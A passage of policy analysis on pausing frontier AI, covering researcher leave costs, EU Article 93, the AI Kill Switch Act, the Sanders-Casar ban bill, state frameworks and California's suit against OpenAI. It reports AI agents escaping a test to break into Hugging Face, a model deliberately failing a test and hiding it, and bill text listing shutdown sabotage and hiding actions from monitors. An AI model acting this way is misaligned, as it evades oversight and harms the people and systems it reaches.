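Paid leave may be affordable compared with the other costs of a pause. Assuming 200 researchers each earn $1 million a year, six months of leave would cost $100 million, close to the upper estimate given earlier for leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks. Leave would also keep the researchers employed. This matters in California, where companies generally cannot enforce contracts that bar former employees from joining a competitor. Agreeing not to hire one another's staff would be legally risky for developers, because competition law restricts such agreements.

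Some commenters thought the problem was smaller than the post suggested. Software companies often move people between very different teams. Employees who maintain servers or prepare data could continue much as before, and only a relatively small group of researchers would need new projects. Many of those researchers might already have ideas for safety research. A company with a large safety program could find work for them more easily than one that had to create a program during the pause.

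One commenter doubted that keeping researchers would slow rivals for long, because tens of thousands of new people could learn the same skills and AI could eventually replace much of the researchers' work. This objection applies mostly to pauses lasting years. In a pause of a few weeks, rivals would have little time to train new specialists, but employees would also have less reason to leave.

The pauses of 2026 provide only indirect evidence. Anthropic moved staff from building models to safety and security work, much like the reassignment the post recommends, but this does not show whether the employees welcomed the change. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks but kept smaller training runs and evaluations going, so many researchers probably still had work. Neither company tested what would happen if most model-building work stopped for months while competitors were hiring.

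Employees may also press a company to pause. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and a developer with staff like that might lose some of them if it continued development after its own policy called for a stop.

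## Stops ordered by governments: what laws and bills specify

A government may be able to force a developer to pause. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Export controls are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, and they include no test of how dangerous a model must be to warrant withdrawal. The government lifted the controls 18 days later without publishing a standard for future cases.

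The European Union's AI Act includes a power written specifically for AI models. Two bills in the U.S. Congress would create others. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would let the government shut down a model after an incident. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would impose a pause on every developer of advanced AI.

| | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
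|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop? | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | Congress, by passing the bill |
| On what finding? | The measure is necessary and appropriate | A "covered incident" has occurred | None about a particular model |
| What stops? | Supply of the model in the EU | Inference and users' access | Development of advanced AI |
| How fast? | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline | Immediately |
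| What appeal? | EU courts | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | None in the sponsors' summary |
| How does it end? | No set procedure | No set procedure | A new department is running and has issued rules |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It places extra duties on models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a news report on the congressman's website, describes powers to inspect models due for release, restrict access to the EU market and fine developers.

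Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict a model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A case might begin with an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model. It may open a dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Before imposing a measure, it normally has to give the developer at least 10 working days to respond, but in an urgent case it can act first. The developer can challenge a binding decision in court within two months. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

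Under Article 93, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before it can request safeguards, but not before it can request a withdrawal. It would probably still want at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, because it would have to persuade a court that the measure was proportionate.

The Act is much weaker on training because it does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could keep Astra out of Europe, but Article 93 would not let it stop the RL run that OpenAI restarted in August for future versions. It also could not have ended the July hacking tests of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

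Article 93 also has no provision on securing weights, and a recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The article does not specify what a developer must show to bring back a withdrawn model, whereas the FDA must answer a drug company's complete response to a clinical hold within 30 days.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill on July 23, 2026, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model's inference, end all access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. At the prices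 assumed earlier for idle chips, 100,000 GPUs would use $100 million worth of computing in two to three weeks.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these actions only after determining that a covered incident had occurred and consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage also counts.

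The developer would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The department would check by audit or inspection. A developer that objected could petition the secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the petition would fail. The developer would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

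It is unclear whether the secretary could have used this power in July 2026. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents left their environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for other structured testing. The text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the drafters may not have had this kind of attack in mind.

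The reporting deadline would not have helped either. Developers would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. OpenAI learned of the break-in on July 20, so it could have waited until August 4 to report it, six days after it found the last checkpoint.

The actions listed in the bill concern running a model, not training it. An order to stop inference would also halt RL, but pretraining could continue. The list is not exhaustive, so the secretary could try to order more, but a developer might dispute whether a power over "user access" and inference extends to a partly trained model that nobody uses yet.

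Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators. It also rules out deletion, which Anthropic's policy once required as a last resort. But the bill doesn't require the developer to lock the files, change their encryption keys or search for other copies.

The bill's biggest omission is a way to end an order after the developer has fixed the problem. The 48-hour petition comes too early for that; in July 2026, OpenAI was still finding workloads to shut down ten days into its stop. A developer under an order would have to negotiate its release, as Anthropic did with Fable, or ask a court to overturn the original decision.

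A developer that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is well above the $5 million to $7 million a day estimated earlier for 100,000 idle chips, but less than the daily income from a model that earns over $7.3 billion a year. The bill also lets the secretary refer violations to the attorney general, who could seek a court order, and the threat of that might matter more than the fine to a developer with such a successful model.

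### The bill to pause advanced AI

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced a bill on September 23, 2026, that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

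That threshold is low for 2026. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would pass the threshold in about three days if each GPU performed 400 trillion operations a second, roughly the rate Meta achieved.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A developer could not shorten it by improving its safeguards, because both conditions depend on the government. "Fully staffed" is hard to define. Slow hiring or a lawsuit over the rules could prolong the pause for years.

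After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). US developers would be in a similar position to drug companies, which need permission before they begin a trial.

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors' summary includes no equivalent instructions for the weights of paused models and no exception for safety testing. If the pause covered such testing, developers would struggle to produce the evidence the new department would presumably want.

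Sanders and Casar presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the pause pledges of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and says that none of the three had taken "meaningful steps" to back them up. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had held back its largest RL run in August. But Meta and Anthropic had both replaced the policies that contained their pledges, and they could not replace a law in the same way.

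The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This is a serious drafting problem. OpenAI's tests found that Astra could deliberately fail a test and hide it, so a strict reading might require OpenAI to withdraw a product customers already use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

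The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors for confronting the risk but wanted a "more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Whether state laws make a promised pause binding

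California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They do not set up a procedure for officials to order a pause. A state might still be able to punish a developer that ignores a pause clause in its own framework.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If the developer does not follow it, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised in its framework to halt training at a certain threshold would break the law if it crossed that threshold and kept training.

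SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents, but it does not require the framework to include a pause. The developer can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" gives the attorney general almost nothing to enforce.

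OpenAI's halt clause is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its compliance with California's SB 53. OpenAI could argue that only the second document is binding. California could reply that both documents describe how the company manages catastrophic risk, and that SB 53 separately prohibits misleading statements on that subject. If California won that argument, a court would still have to decide what "development" means.

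New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law more closely, including the requirement that developers comply with the frameworks they publish. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. How Illinois's law affects a promised pause depends on whether it requires developers to follow their frameworks or only to publish them.

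A fine alone would be a weak deterrent. At the prices assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle costs $1 million in three to five hours, so a developer that considered only money would pay the fine and keep training.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A court order could do more than a fine. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law.

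Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices, abate the nuisance, pay restitution, and give up any resulting profits. The state also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organizations it is suing. None of these remedies explicitly requires OpenAI to halt training or withdraw a model.

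An order to cease could still amount to a partial pause. The complaint accuses OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the court agreed and prohibited this, OpenAI would have to stop any test or training run without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The judge would need to define "adequate", set a deadline and decide what evidence would allow the work to resume.

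The wording would also affect how soon the order took effect. In California, an order that forbids conduct generally stays in force during an appeal, but an appeal suspends an order that requires new action. The state could therefore stop unsafe tests sooner than it could make OpenAI build better safeguards.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each organization, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer separately.

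OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. If other labs have the same problem, that is a reason for a rule covering all of them, which a suit against one company cannot provide.

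### Amodei's proposal

Amodei proposed such a rule on November 30. His law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. He considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He calls his plan an early outline, and Congress would have to turn it into rules on evidence, deadlines and appeals.

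He also wants developers to wait before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The legally required wait would be 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). It would restrict one use of a model, so staff could presumably continue building its successor with older tools. It would also be easier to enforce than a pause that depends on a capability threshold, because it would end on a known date, but reaching that date would not show that the model is safe.

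David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who had criticized Anthropic over Fable, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. This means companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests, often by making it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market. Large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. The objection applies less to the waiting period, which would mainly delay developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

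Amodei (2026) wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had kept advocating "well-considered regulation" even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture. This persistence does not answer the accusation. A better answer would be to exempt small developers from the most expensive requirements until their models reached the frontier.

Lifland criticizes the plan for doing too little. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, a law that delays each American model by 60 to 90 days could allow time for safety work and negotiations, but would not by itself make the risk very small.
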